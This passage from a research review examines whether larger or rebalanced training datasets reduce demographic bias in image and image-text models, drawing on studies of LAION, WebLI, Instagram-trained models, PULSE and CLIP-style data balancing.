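Rolf and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that predicts a number from a set of measurements. The measurements have the same effect in both groups, but each group has a different baseline. With 100 measurements, a group's extra error from limited data is roughly proportional to 1/n_g + 100/n, where n_g is the number of examples from that group and n is the total. If 100 of 10,000 examples come from the smaller group, both terms equal 0.01 for that group. Adding 100 examples from that group would roughly halve the first term, while halving the second would take 10,000 more examples, which could come from either group.

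They then trained models on five datasets, changing the groups' shares while keeping the total size fixed. Two of the datasets contained images. The first was drawn from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. The model had to decide whether the thing pictured travels by air or land, and the groups were animals and vehicles. Overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. Between those points it changed little, even though each group's error could change considerably.

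Rolf and colleagues also varied the total size to fit the formula. For animals and vehicles, t was close to zero, so each group's error depended almost entirely on its own pictures. The exponent c for animals was 0.47, which would make the smaller group's error in the 90/10 example 2.8 times the larger's instead of 1.73 times.

The second image dataset had photographs of skin lesions, which the model sorted into benign and malignant. Adding pictures from younger patients barely improved results for patients aged 55 and over, but adding older patients' pictures did improve results for younger ones. With 1,000 training pictures from each age group, the fitted values give the model about a 6.6% chance of ranking a younger patient's benign lesion above a malignant one. Another 1,000 pictures from older patients would lower that to 6.1%, and another 1,000 from younger patients would lower it to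 5.9%. These figures are more useful for illustrating the formula than for predicting results, because Rolf and colleagues found that quite different values could fit the same data.

The formula also implies that, if the groups differ only in size, average error across the whole population is lowest when a small group's share of the dataset is larger than its share of the population. For a group that makes up 10% of the population, with c = 0.25, the best share of the dataset is about 15%. So even a developer who cares only about average error has a reason to over-represent small groups.

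Adding training images can also make a model worse. The lesion pictures came from several studies, and one study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. All 7,401 showed benign lesions. Leaving that study out raised the model's ranking score on lesions from the other studies, from 0.890 to 0.905. The formula cannot reproduce this result because the performance it predicts never gets worse as data is added.

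Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried to predict when a group's share of the training data affects how well a model performs. They gave partly trained models a second round of training, varying a group's share of the data in that round from 0 to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the second round included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source when the second round included none from that source.

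A group's scarcity in the first round of training did not reliably predict whether it would benefit from a larger share in the second. The distance between groups in the model's embeddings was a better predictor. If two groups' embeddings largely overlap, examples from one can stand in for examples from the other. However, the models were trained on a random sample of each dataset in the first round, so a group with a 0% share in the second was not necessarily absent from training.

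Neither team tested web photographs of people sorted by race. Alloula and colleagues also found power-law fits so unstable that they fitted straight lines instead. The evidence supports counting a group's own pictures as well as the total, but it doesn't give values of s, t or c for a dataset like LAION-5B.

### Why associations can survive growth

More data usually reduces a model's mistakes, but a stereotype the model learns may be an accurate description of its data. Suppose that 80% of the people pictured with the word "nurse" on the web are women. The share of women would usually be between 72% and 88% in a random sample of 100 such pictures, and between 79.9% and 80.1% in a random sample of a million. A larger sample therefore makes the model's estimate of the 80% share more precise, without moving it towards 50%.

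Pointwise mutual information (PMI) also stays the same if every count grows tenfold. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that CLIP models trained on LAION-400M had an accuracy gap of 14% between the concept pairs with the highest and lowest PMI in that dataset. Girrbach and colleagues found that how often women appeared with each of more than 2,000 social categories in LAION-400M explained 57 to 71% of the variation in one CLIP model's gender bias. Both results come from one dataset size, so they show that associations in the data carry over to models, but not what happens as the data grows.

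Models can also exaggerate an association, and more data may reduce the exaggeration. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) divided small pictures into two classes and inverted more of one class than the other, so that inversion became a clue to the class. They measured whether the model's predictions were more closely tied to inversion than the true labels were. Beyond a certain training-set size, the exaggeration shrank as they added pictures. It was also small for very small training sets, probably because the models had not yet learned the association.

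Hall and colleagues note that a model that does not exaggerate the bias in its data still reproduces it. In the nurse example, more pictures might bring a model that predicts women 90% of the time down to the 80% in its data. They could also teach it to recognise a nurse by the uniform or the ward, so that it relied less on gender when those clues were visible. An image generator prompted only with "a nurse" has no such clues, and would probably still show women 80% of the time.

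## Experiments on larger datasets, 2022–2026

A larger dataset usually gives a model more pictures of every group, even if the groups' shares stay the same. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the model fairer. In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) trained models on a billion Instagram photographs and concluded that these models were fairer and less biased than models trained on ImageNet. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared LAION-400M with a dataset more than five times its size and concluded that "scale exacerbates hateful content".

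The two teams measured different things, so both could be right. More data might help a model recognise rare languages and places, change the gaps in accuracy between groups, or strengthen associations between groups and ideas such as crime. Most of the experiments also changed something besides the amount of data, such as where the pictures came from or how strictly software filtered them.

### Rare languages and places

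Wang and colleagues came closest to changing only the amount of data. They trained small, medium and large SigLIP models on each of three datasets: random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion image-text pairs from WebLI-100B, and all 100 billion pairs. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter for quality. Every model processed 100 billion pairs, so those trained on the smallest sample went through it 100 times, while those trained on the full dataset used each pair once.

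Keeping the amount of training equal makes the results easier to interpret. Telugu, a language of southern India, makes up less than 0.04% of the web. At that rate, the full dataset has up to 40 million Telugu pairs and the 10-billion sample has up to 4 million. A model trained on the sample goes through each pair ten times, so both models get about the same amount of training on Telugu. If the full dataset gives better results, it is probably because its Telugu pairs are more varied.

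The table gives the large model's accuracy. In the caption tests, it had to find the right caption for each of 3,600 photographs.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu captions | 3.6% | 26.9% | 34.7% |
| Maori captions | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| English captions | 46.8% | 48.6% | 50.4% |
| Guessing the country of Dollar Street photographs | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
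| Naming the items in Dollar Street photographs | 50.0% | 51.4% | 52.7% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 52.0% | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |

Increasing the dataset from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs raised the Telugu score by 7.8 points and the English score by only 1.8. The Maori score stayed at around 1%, so some languages are too rare to benefit even at this size.

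Wang and colleagues highlight the medium model, which located 35.9% of the Dollar Street photographs after training on 10 billion pairs and 41.7% after training on 100 billion. It had located 36.4% with 1 billion pairs, so the first tenfold increase did not improve the result, while the second added 5.8 points. The large model gained about 5.5 points with each tenfold increase.

Across all the tests of cultural diversity, the improvement between 10 and 100 billion pairs was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but on established benchmarks such as ImageNet and COCO it was not (p = 0.9). A developer who looked only at the established benchmarks would have little reason to collect the extra 90 billion pairs. Wang and colleagues also built the medium models into PaliGemma, which writes captions and answers questions about pictures, and found that the larger datasets did not consistently improve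 its results.

The extra data helped much more with guessing where a photograph came from than with naming what was in it. When the dataset grew from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs, the large model's score for naming household items rose by 1.2 points and the medium model's fell by 0.9. A model can learn that a kitchen is probably in Burkina Faso without learning to recognise the stove. Neither skill indicates how well the model handles faces.

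Wang and colleagues also tested whether a CLIP filter does harm beyond removing captions in other languages. They compared three sets of 5 billion English pairs, one selected by a CLIP filter, one by another filter trained on web data, and one at random. The CLIP-filtered set gave the best results on Western-centred benchmarks, but both filtered sets did worse than the random one on cultural diversity, and filtering worsened some fairness results. All three sets were in English and the same size, so the loss must come from which English pairs the filters kept.

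Repeating pairs in the seven rare languages raised their combined share of the training data from 0.5% to 7%. This improved results for those languages and slightly lowered them for others, with a gain overall. Scores on the tests of cultural diversity rose a little, while scores on most other tests fell slightly. Repeating pairs is far cheaper than collecting another 90 billion, but it adds nothing that the existing pairs don't show.

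### Gaps in accuracy between groups

Goyal and colleagues took their billion photographs at random from public Instagram posts outside the European Union and used no labels. They made two altered versions of each picture, for instance by cropping it, and trained the model to sort both into the same cluster.

"Vision Models Are More Robust and Fair When Pretrained on Uncurated Images Without Supervision" (2022) describes its Instagram photographs as "naturally" representing the world's geographic and demographic diversity, because a sample of 10 million included 192 countries. That count shows only that few countries were missing altogether. China has blocked Instagram since 2014, so its share of the photographs must be far below its share of the world's population. The sample had more content from women than from men, unlike most of the datasets that researchers have audited.

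One test used frames from 2,982 videos of people who had stated their own age and gender. For each person, software searched 24,108 faces from UTKFace for the one with the most similar embedding. The match counted as correct if both people had the same gender.

| Training | Darker women | Lighter women | Darker men | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, without labels | 50.3% | 71.6% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
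| Instagram, same model and method | 78.2% | 93.7% | 97.5% | 94.9% |
| Instagram, larger model | 90.3% | 96.8% | 96.1% | 95.4% |

Using Instagram data with the same model and method cut the error rate for darker-skinned women from 49.7% to 21.8%, and a model about 15 times as large cut it to 9.7%. That rate fell from 6.6 times the rate for lighter-skinned men to 4.3 times and then 2.1 times, so both the absolute and relative gaps narrowed.

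The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from having more pictures. The Instagram dataset was nearly 800 times as large as ImageNet's contest set, but its pictures were also different. ImageNet's builders looked for pictures of objects, whereas Instagram users mostly post pictures of their own lives. Training the same model on a million Instagram photographs would have helped separate the effect of the dataset's size from the effect of its content.

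Goyal and colleagues also tested the models on Dollar Street's household items. Accuracy rose from 48.3% with the ImageNet model to 59.5% with an Instagram model for low-income homes, and from 77.9% to 86.0% for high-income homes. The researchers emphasise the relative gains, which were 23% for low-income homes and 10% for high-income ones. The absolute gap narrowed from 29.6 to 26.5 points. But errors fell by a larger fraction in high-income homes, so the ratio of the low-income error rate to the high-income one rose from 2.3 to 2.9. A larger Instagram model left the absolute gap almost unchanged, at 26.9 points. The training method also differed in this test, since the ImageNet model had learned from labels and the Instagram models had not.

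In *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, Singh, Gustafson and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict the hashtags on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs. They started with hashtags from American users' posts and matched them to WordNet, the English database behind ImageNet's categories. They also repeated photographs with rare hashtags about 100 times. Even at this scale, the researchers chose which hashtags to include and how often they appeared in training.

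The accuracy of one of these models differed widely between countries on Dollar Street. On a private collection of millions of photographs from 15 countries, it was between 65% and 70% for every country. Singh and colleagues trust the private collection more because it is larger and more carefully collected. But it may also show fewer very poor homes, which Dollar Street deliberately includes. Either way, Singh and colleagues did not compare the model with one trained on fewer photographs, so their results are weak evidence that a larger dataset narrows the gaps.

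The WebLI-100B experiment includes such a comparison. Wang and colleagues report that training on 100 billion pairs tends to reduce disparities overall. Their results support this for regions, but much less for income. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the highest- and lowest-scoring income groups in Dollar Street and regions in GeoDE.

| Gap and model | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
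|---|---|---|---|
| Income, small model | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Income, medium model | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Income, large model | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| Region, small model | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Region, medium model | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Region, large model | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

For every model, the gap between regions was smallest with 100 billion pairs. The income gap narrowed for the small model, widened slightly for the medium one and barely changed for the large one. The medium model's accuracy on the poorest homes fell from 35.7% to 33.7% between 10 and 100 billion pairs.

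Between 10 and 100 billion pairs, the small model's regional gap narrowed by 1.1 points, but 0.7 of that came from worse results in Europe. The medium model's gap narrowed because its accuracy rose more in Africa, from 91.8% to 93.5%, than in Europe, where it rose from 95.8% to 96.2%.

One likely reason for the difference between region and income is that copying more of the web adds pictures from every region, but few from homes without internet access. Another is that Dollar Street sometimes labels an object by its use, which more web data would not correct. Wang and colleagues tested neither explanation.

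### Hateful captions

A larger dataset could also have a worse mix of content. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane and colleagues compared 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M with 12.8 million from the larger LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They used pysentimiento to score each caption from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive language.

The share of captions scoring above 0.5 on at least one of the three measures was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en, an increase of about 15%. The researchers report a more cautious 12%, which compares the top of the first estimate's margin of error with the bottom of the second's. Because the margins don't overlap, sampling error is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

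The number of such captions grew much faster than their share. Applied to the whole datasets, the two rates give about 1.2 million captions in LAION-400M and 8 million in LAION-2B-en. If the rate had not changed, the larger dataset would have had about 6.9 million, so most of the growth came from adding more pairs.

The higher rate may not be a result of size, because LAION also loosened its CLIP filter for the larger dataset. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the increase. They also suggest that LAION's software may have reached lower-quality parts of Common Crawl. Someone could separate these explanations by applying the same CLIP threshold to both datasets and counting again.

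It is also unclear how many of the captions are truly hateful. One that scored 0.90 for hate is a political headline attacking Joe Biden for spending money on "illegal immigrants". Another, about a "slave" and a "mistress", appears to describe pornography. Both could teach a model something unpleasant, but they pose different problems. The researchers did not measure which groups the captions insulted or how the pictures showed those groups.

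Filtering by LAION's safety tags removes only some hateful captions because the tags are based on the image. Among pairs in LAION-2B-en tagged as safe, 0.24% of captions scored above 0.5 for hateful language. Some of these captions described sexual violence against women but were paired with harmless images. Checking the text as well as the image would catch more of them at any dataset size.

### Faces labelled as criminals

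Researchers often test models for racist associations by having them choose a label for a face. The results depend heavily on the labels and photographs. Singh and colleagues found that their model might predict "#mugshot" and "#prison" more often for Black people in UTKFace. They then discovered that UTKFace contains many real mug shots, for which "#mugshot" is the correct label, and that a disproportionate number of these show Black people.

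Goyal and colleagues adapted their models to ImageNet's categories and counted how often the models gave faces labels such as "gorilla", "swine" or "prison". The model pretrained on ImageNet with labels gave animal labels to 1.8% to 6.0% of people, depending on gender and skin type. The range was 0.1% to 0.7% for the Instagram model of the same size, and 0.1% to 0.3% for a model pretrained on ImageNet without labels. The improvement therefore seems to come from pretraining without labels rather than from the larger dataset. However, the Instagram data made the model better at recognising women as people. It labelled 73 to 79% of them "face" or "people", compared with about 58% for the ImageNet model trained without labels.

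Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, studied CLIP models trained on the two LAION datasets. They used the 597 portraits in the Chicago Face Database. Each model had eight labels to choose from: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person. The researchers turned the similarity between a portrait and each label into a probability:

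probability of label j = exp(100 × similarity to j) ÷ Σ exp(100 × similarity to each label)

Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B-en raised the large model's probability of "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men, but lowered it for the smaller models by 20% and 47%, respectively. The smaller models also became more likely to predict "human being", while the large one became less likely to. The paper's abstract reports that ape labels declined with more data, but its results section describes them as close to zero for both datasets, so they could not have fallen much.

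The increase for the large model is troubling, but the evidence that dataset size caused it is weak. Only four of the 14 models tested had trained on the larger dataset, and only one of those four was large. Many of the others were copies of the same model saved after successive passes through the data. Nobody knows whether training the large model again from a different random start would give the same result.

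Models trained on the larger dataset also received more training. The names of the published models indicate that the large model trained on LAION-400M made 32 passes through the data, processing about 13 billion pairs in total, while its counterpart trained on the larger dataset processed 32 billion. The filter threshold and the number of pairs in each training step also differed. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that factors beyond their control, including the amount of training, probably affected the results.

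The number of faces is a smaller problem than the choice of labels. With 197 Black people in the test, random sampling error is at most about 7 percentage points. But "human being" was the only inoffensive label, and the formula magnifies small differences in similarity. If a portrait's similarity is 0.25 to "criminal" and 0.24 to "human being", with the other labels far behind, the probability of "criminal" is 73%. If the two scores swap, it falls to 27%. The researchers say that different labels could easily reverse the findings.

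The portraits may also have encouraged the "criminal" label, because a neutral face in a standardised photograph looks rather like a mugshot. The large models gave that label to 77% of Black faces, 71% of Latino faces, 61% of white faces and 28% of Asian faces. The resemblance could explain why the label was so common, but not why it was more common for some groups, since everyone posed the same way and wore the same grey T-shirt.

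Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, tested CLIP models trained on the same two datasets with other photographs and labels. They used about 11,000 FairFace portraits and 4,934 pictures from PATA, which shows people in settings such as offices and laboratories. Their measure of skew is the relative difference between two groups' rates:

skew = (higher rate − lower rate) ÷ lower rate

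If a model labels 6% of one group and 4% of another as criminals, the skew is 0.5. For race, the researchers average the skew over every pair of groups. The table gives the skew for crime-related labels.

| Model and photographs | Race, 400M | Race, 2B | Gender, 400M | Gender, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, FairFace | 1.64 | 1.30 | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| Small, PATA | 0.69 | 1.34 | 1.86 | 1.98 |
| Large, FairFace | 2.76 | 4.02 | 2.18 | 2.65 |
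| Large, PATA | 2.18 | 4.64 | 3.10 | 1.24 |

Al Sahili and colleagues also measured skew for negative words about people's warmth and about their competence or drive, which makes 24 comparisons in all. With the larger dataset, skew rose in 14 of these and fell in 10, although they write that every measure of bias got worse.

For the large model, racial skew in crime labels rose on both sets of photographs, which supports the result from the Chicago portraits. Both teams took their models from OpenCLIP, a public collection, and apparently tested the same pair of large models. Their agreement therefore shows that the pattern does not depend on one set of faces or labels, but it does not show whether a second training run would produce the same pattern.

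The crime labels did not become more common overall. The large model gave them to 3% of FairFace portraits with either dataset, a tiny fraction of the rate in the Chicago test. When rates are this low, a few portraits can greatly change the ratio between them. FairFace has about 1,565 test portraits per race, so if one group's rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, only about eight people would lose the label, but the skew between that group and one with a 5% rate would rise from 4 to 9.

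The source of the data made a clearer difference than its size, at least for gender. OpenAI's large CLIP model and a LAION-400M model of the same size were each trained on about 400 million image-text pairs. On FairFace, the gender skew in crime labels was 0.23 for OpenAI's model and 2.18 for the LAION model. On PATA, it was 0.20 and 3.10. According to the paper's abstract, switching to LAION improves gender fairness, the opposite of these results.

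### Gender, jobs and first impressions

The WebLI-100B models avoid some of these problems because they received equal training on random samples. Wang and colleagues tested whether each model matched random ImageNet pictures more closely with "male" or "female". The models matched 83 to 88% of the pictures more closely with "male", and this share did not fall consistently with more data. For the large model, it was 86.8% with 1 billion pairs and 86.6% with 100 billion.

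This is an odd test, since many ImageNet pictures show animals or objects, and captions may use "male" more often for animals. The occupation test is easier to interpret. The researchers showed the large model faces from FairFace and had it choose between two jobs or roles, such as nurse or doctor, or secretary or manager. The link between gender and the model's choices was no weaker with 100 billion image-text pairs than with 10 billion.

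Models trained on more data may also learn prejudices that they would otherwise miss. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* compares 43 CLIP models with people's first impressions of faces. Only models trained on the largest dataset reproduced human-like impressions of traits that nobody can see in a face, such as trustworthiness or sexuality. If captions express these impressions rarely or indirectly, a model may need a huge dataset to learn them, as it does to learn a language that is rare in the data, such as Telugu.

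Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, looked for a general relationship across 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They measured how strongly each model linked groups with pleasant or unpleasant words and pictures. For a face or name w, the score is

s(w) = average similarity to pleasant items − average similarity to unpleasant items

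and the size of the association is

d = (average s for group X − average s for group Y) ÷ standard deviation of s across both groups

If d is 0.5, one group's average is half a standard deviation closer to "pleasant" than the other's. The researchers ran 26 such tests on every model, which gave 3,406 results. They then estimated how the results varied with the dataset, its size, and the model's design and size.

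The choice of dataset had a significant effect, but dataset size did not. Compared with models trained on CC12M, d was about 0.33 higher for models trained on LAION and 0.61 higher for models trained on data selected by Data Filtering Networks, which use a neural network to choose image-text pairs. Ghate and colleagues conclude that filters designed to improve accuracy tend to increase social bias.

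That conclusion needs some caution. The 26 tests include harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant things and insects with unpleasant ones. More accurate models had stronger associations of this kind, whereas most results for race and age had no significant relationship with accuracy. Some of the 0.61 may therefore reflect models learning ordinary associations better. CC12M is also the smallest of the datasets, which makes it harder to separate the effect of its contents from that of its size.

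### Which disagreements remain

*Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair* and *Into the LAION's Den* are mostly compatible because they measured different things. A model can get better at matching the gender of darker-skinned women while the captions in another dataset become more hateful. The WebLI-100B results are also consistent with each other. The larger dataset supplied the varied examples of Telugu that the models had lacked, but it did not weaken the link between women and nursing because it added more of the same examples they already had in abundance.

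Two disagreements are harder to explain. According to Ghate and colleagues, Hugo Berg and others found in 2022 that CLIP models trained on larger datasets had less gender bias. That study compared only nine models, so differences between their data sources could easily have been mistaken for an effect of size. The comparison of 131 models is stronger evidence, though other people had trained those models in many different ways.

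With a larger dataset, the label "criminal" became more common for Black and Latino men in a large model and less common in small ones. Large models may learn subtle associations that small ones cannot, and may need a large dataset to do so. The study of first impressions fits this explanation, but a difference in training could have produced the same pattern. Researchers could test which explanation is right by training several large models on random samples of one dataset, with the same amount of training for each, and then testing them with several lists of labels. Wang and colleagues trained suitable models, but their tests of association covered only gender.

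## Whether balancing the data balances the model, 2020–2026

In June 2020, a Twitter user gave a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a program that turns low-resolution faces into sharp ones, and it produced a white man's face. VentureBeat reported that PULSE also turned Muhammad Ali into a white man and gave Samuel L. Jackson blonde hair. AI researchers then argued publicly about whether better data would have prevented this. Experiments that changed the mix of people in training data have since given a fuller answer than either side had at the time.

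### The PULSE dispute

*PULSE* (2020), by Menon, Damian and colleagues at Duke University, describes a program that takes a blurry picture of a face and searches for a face that matches it when shrunk to the same size. The candidates come from StyleGAN, an image generator pretrained on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a set of faces that Nvidia researchers had compiled. Many different faces can match, so the program does not recover the original face, and the result also depends on how it searches.

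Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the data. According to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, he wrote that PULSE made everyone look white because Flickr-Faces-HQ mainly shows white people. He added that everyone would look African if someone trained the same system on pictures from Senegal.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team and co-wrote *Gender Shades*, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She told LeCun to listen to people from marginalised communities and pointed him to a tutorial she had helped give, in which she argued that fairness is also about society and that computer vision researchers should understand how widely their technology is used to marginalise people.

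LeCun answered that he had never meant data was the only cause. He listed four others: how developers design the features a model uses, its architecture, its training objective, and how people deploy it. But he maintained that data was the main cause in most modern systems, because they learn their own features. The most efficient remedy, he said, was to train a model on equal numbers of examples from each category. Critics replied that this remedy was itself a design choice. Many also found it condescending that he lectured a Black woman on her own field and asked for a less emotional discussion, while others thought he was arguing in good faith.

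LeCun and Gebru were partly answering different questions. He was explaining the output of one program, and she was talking about harm in general. If police use face recognition mostly in Black neighbourhoods, neither equal accuracy for every race nor any change to the training data will make that use fair.

Even for PULSE, the data may not be the whole explanation. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the artist Mario Klingemann used the same StyleGAN model and Obama picture but started the search from different random points, and he got more varied faces, including more non-white ones. StyleGAN could therefore produce such faces, and PULSE's search had missed them. But this was only one photograph, and the mostly white training data could still explain why searches tended to end at a white face.

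The two causes can combine. Suppose that 70% of the faces that fit a blurry picture, weighted by how common they are in the training data, are white. A program that picks one of them at random will return a white face 70% of the time, while a program that always picks the most common type will return one every time. Both programs favour white faces because of the data, but the selection rule determines how strongly.

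The choice of test pictures mattered too. Menon and colleagues note in a model card they added after the dispute that almost 90% of the faces in their test set, CelebA HQ, were white. Because CelebA HQ was the accepted benchmark for this kind of program, they warn that racial bias in the field could go unnoticed.

### Equal shares and equal accuracy

Researchers can test LeCun's remedy by training the same model on several mixes of people and seeing which mix gives the smallest gap between groups.

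Face recognition is usually more accurate for men, and a common explanation is that the training sets contain too few women. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer tested this in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020). They made seven subsets of each of two datasets, with different ratios of men to women, and used three training methods on each subset, for a total of 42 models. Training on equal shares of men and women did not produce equal accuracy, or even the smallest gap between them. The ratio that produced the smallest gap did not produce the highest accuracy for women, for men or on average.

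Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues found a similar result for race in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021). Training sets with extra African faces, and one with only African faces, produced more equal results across races than a balanced set.

These results don't mean that shares are irrelevant. They are what one would expect if a model finds some groups harder to learn than others. Suppose that error falls with the number of examples n as a × n^(−0.25), with no floor, and that a is 1 for group A and 1.5 for group B. The two errors are equal when

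n_B ÷ n_A = 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1

so group B would have to make up about 84% of the dataset. The table shows the effect for a dataset of 100,000 people.

| Share of group B | A's error | B's error | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 8.4% |
| 84% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

Closing the gap makes the model 2.1 points worse for A and only 1.2 points better for B. A developer might still prefer the second dataset, for instance if B has had most of the errors in the past. But a single mix will not usually achieve equal shares, equal errors and the lowest average error all at once.

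### Rebalancing a web dataset

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested data balancing by training more than 150 CLIP models on English image-text pairs from WebLI, Google's web dataset. Most of the models processed a billion pairs. The researchers tried to correct the shares of men and women and the associations between gender and occupation at the same time.

They first used an image classifier and a search of the caption to mark each pair for perceived gender and occupation. An algorithm then gave each pair a weight q between 0 and 1, which was its chance of staying in the dataset. It chose the weights so that two averages would be close to zero:

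average of q × (s − π) ≈ 0

average of q × (s − π) × y ≈ 0

Here s is 1 if the pair shows a given group and 0 if not, π is the group's target share, and y is 1 if the pair involves a given occupation. The first condition brings the group's overall share to the target. The second brings its share within an occupation, for example among nurses, to the same target.

For example, a set of 1,000 pictures of one person each might contain 80 female and 20 male nurses, and 360 women and 540 men who are not nurses. If the target is 50% women, the algorithm could keep a quarter of the female nurses, two thirds of the men who are not nurses, and everyone else. That leaves 20 nurses and 360 other people of each gender. Both conditions hold, but 240 pictures are gone and the number of nurses has dropped from 100 to 40. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues were able to keep about 90% of their pairs.

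Even with the direct link between gender and occupation removed, a model could still associate pilots with men if cockpits look like machines and machines appear mostly with men elsewhere in the data. The researchers therefore made a second version of the data in which they also removed the link between gender and 42 terms that might connect it to occupation indirectly, such as "briefcase", "tools" and "computer". They used a language model to suggest the terms.

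Balancing reduced both kinds of bias in the models. To test the default gender, the researchers showed each model 8,000 random ImageNet pictures and measured how much more strongly it matched them with "man" than with "woman". Training on more pairs barely changed this preference. Balancing weakened it, and including the go-betweens often weakened it further. But including them left a stronger association between gender and occupation than simple balancing did, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

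The two biases also responded differently to the order of training. The default preference for "man" shrank sharply when only the last 10% of training used balanced data, and came back just as readily when a model trained on balanced data finished on the original data. Associations with occupations changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, regardless of when that occurred. A developer can therefore correct a model's default gender with a short extra round of training, but needs balanced data from the start to change its gender associations much.

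### What balancing costs

Balancing made the models better at classifying pictures and worse at matching pictures with captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced both effects to their algorithm's having removed many pictures of people. A detector found about 25% fewer adults in the balanced data. That does little harm to classification on ImageNet, where few categories concern people, but it hurts matching on COCO, where about 40% of the pictures have captions that mention people. When the researchers removed pictures of people at random, without balancing the data, they got the same pattern of gains and losses.

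This is a drawback of balancing by deletion, and there may be ways around it. The researchers tried keeping the pictures but replacing words such as "female" and "gentleman" in the captions with neutral ones, which reduced the effect on accuracy.

The drawback also disappeared in a later test. The researchers removed pairs whose text fitted the image poorly, switched from CLIP to SigLIP, and trained on 10 billion pairs. To measure associations, they had the model choose which of two people, a man and a woman, had a given occupation. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between how often the model chose each gender, for the occupation where that gap was largest. MIAP consists of everyday photographs instead of close-ups of faces.

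| Test | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest occupation gap, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Largest occupation gap, UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Largest occupation gap, MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| COCO, right caption in top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| COCO, right image in top five | 73.4% | 73.7% |

A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time. With balanced data, that share fell to 65%. Across the three sets of pictures, balancing removed only 12 to 28% of the largest gap, which supports the researchers' conclusion that balancing helps but is not enough.

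The accuracy results are encouraging, but they come from what appears to be one model of each kind, and the differences are small. The filter, the type of model and the amount of training all changed, so it is also unclear which of them removed the loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues later found that quality filters have a side effect, lowering scores on tests of cultural diversity. All the balancing was for perceived gender, and balancing for race would be harder because race labels are less reliable and there are far fewer pictures of some groups to choose from.

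### Balancing in a released model

Google then used the method in models that anyone can download. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) applied it to WebLI data, taking 90% of the pairs from English web pages and 10% from pages in other languages. The next table compares the new models with the original SigLIP models of the same size. The default-gender score measures, in percentage points, how far a model is from matching random pictures equally often with men and women. The income gap is measured on Dollar Street, as in the WebLI-100B results.

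| Model size (parameters) | Default gender, SigLIP | Default gender, SigLIP 2 | Income gap, SigLIP | Income gap, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 35.6 | 19.4 | 30.2 | 29.7 |
| 303 million | 35.5 | 7.3 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| 400 million | 33.3 | 7.4 | 30.5 | 29.7 |

The middle-sized SigLIP model matched about 85.5% of random pictures with men. If its successor still favors men, it matches about 57% with them. This is a large improvement, and the successor was also more accurate on most standard tests.

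Tschannen and colleagues also changed much else, including the training objectives, so the comparison can't show that balancing was responsible. Adding other languages did not remove the preference for men, since an earlier multilingual SigLIP model, trained without balancing, scored 37.3. This result and the controlled experiments in *CLIP the Bias* make balancing the most likely explanation.

The smallest model improved much less. Tschannen and colleagues observe that larger models tend to be less biased, but size made little difference among the original SigLIP models. The smallest SigLIP 2 models also had an extra final round of training on pairs that another model helped select. Since the last data a model is trained on strongly affects which gender it defaults to, that round may have brought back some of the skew.

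The income gap hardly changed, which is unsurprising because balancing men and women does not add pictures of poor people's homes. The paper gives no results for gender and occupation, although the filtering was meant to weaken that link too. The default is easier to correct than the associations, so we can't assume that the associations fell by as much.

### Predicting a model's gender bias from its data

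Girrbach and colleagues left the data unchanged and used their software-generated labels for LAION-400M to test how well the dataset predicts which words a model associates with women or men.

They used lists of words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and kept those that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they took the matching pictures that showed only women or only men and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured the bias of CLIP models trained on the dataset:

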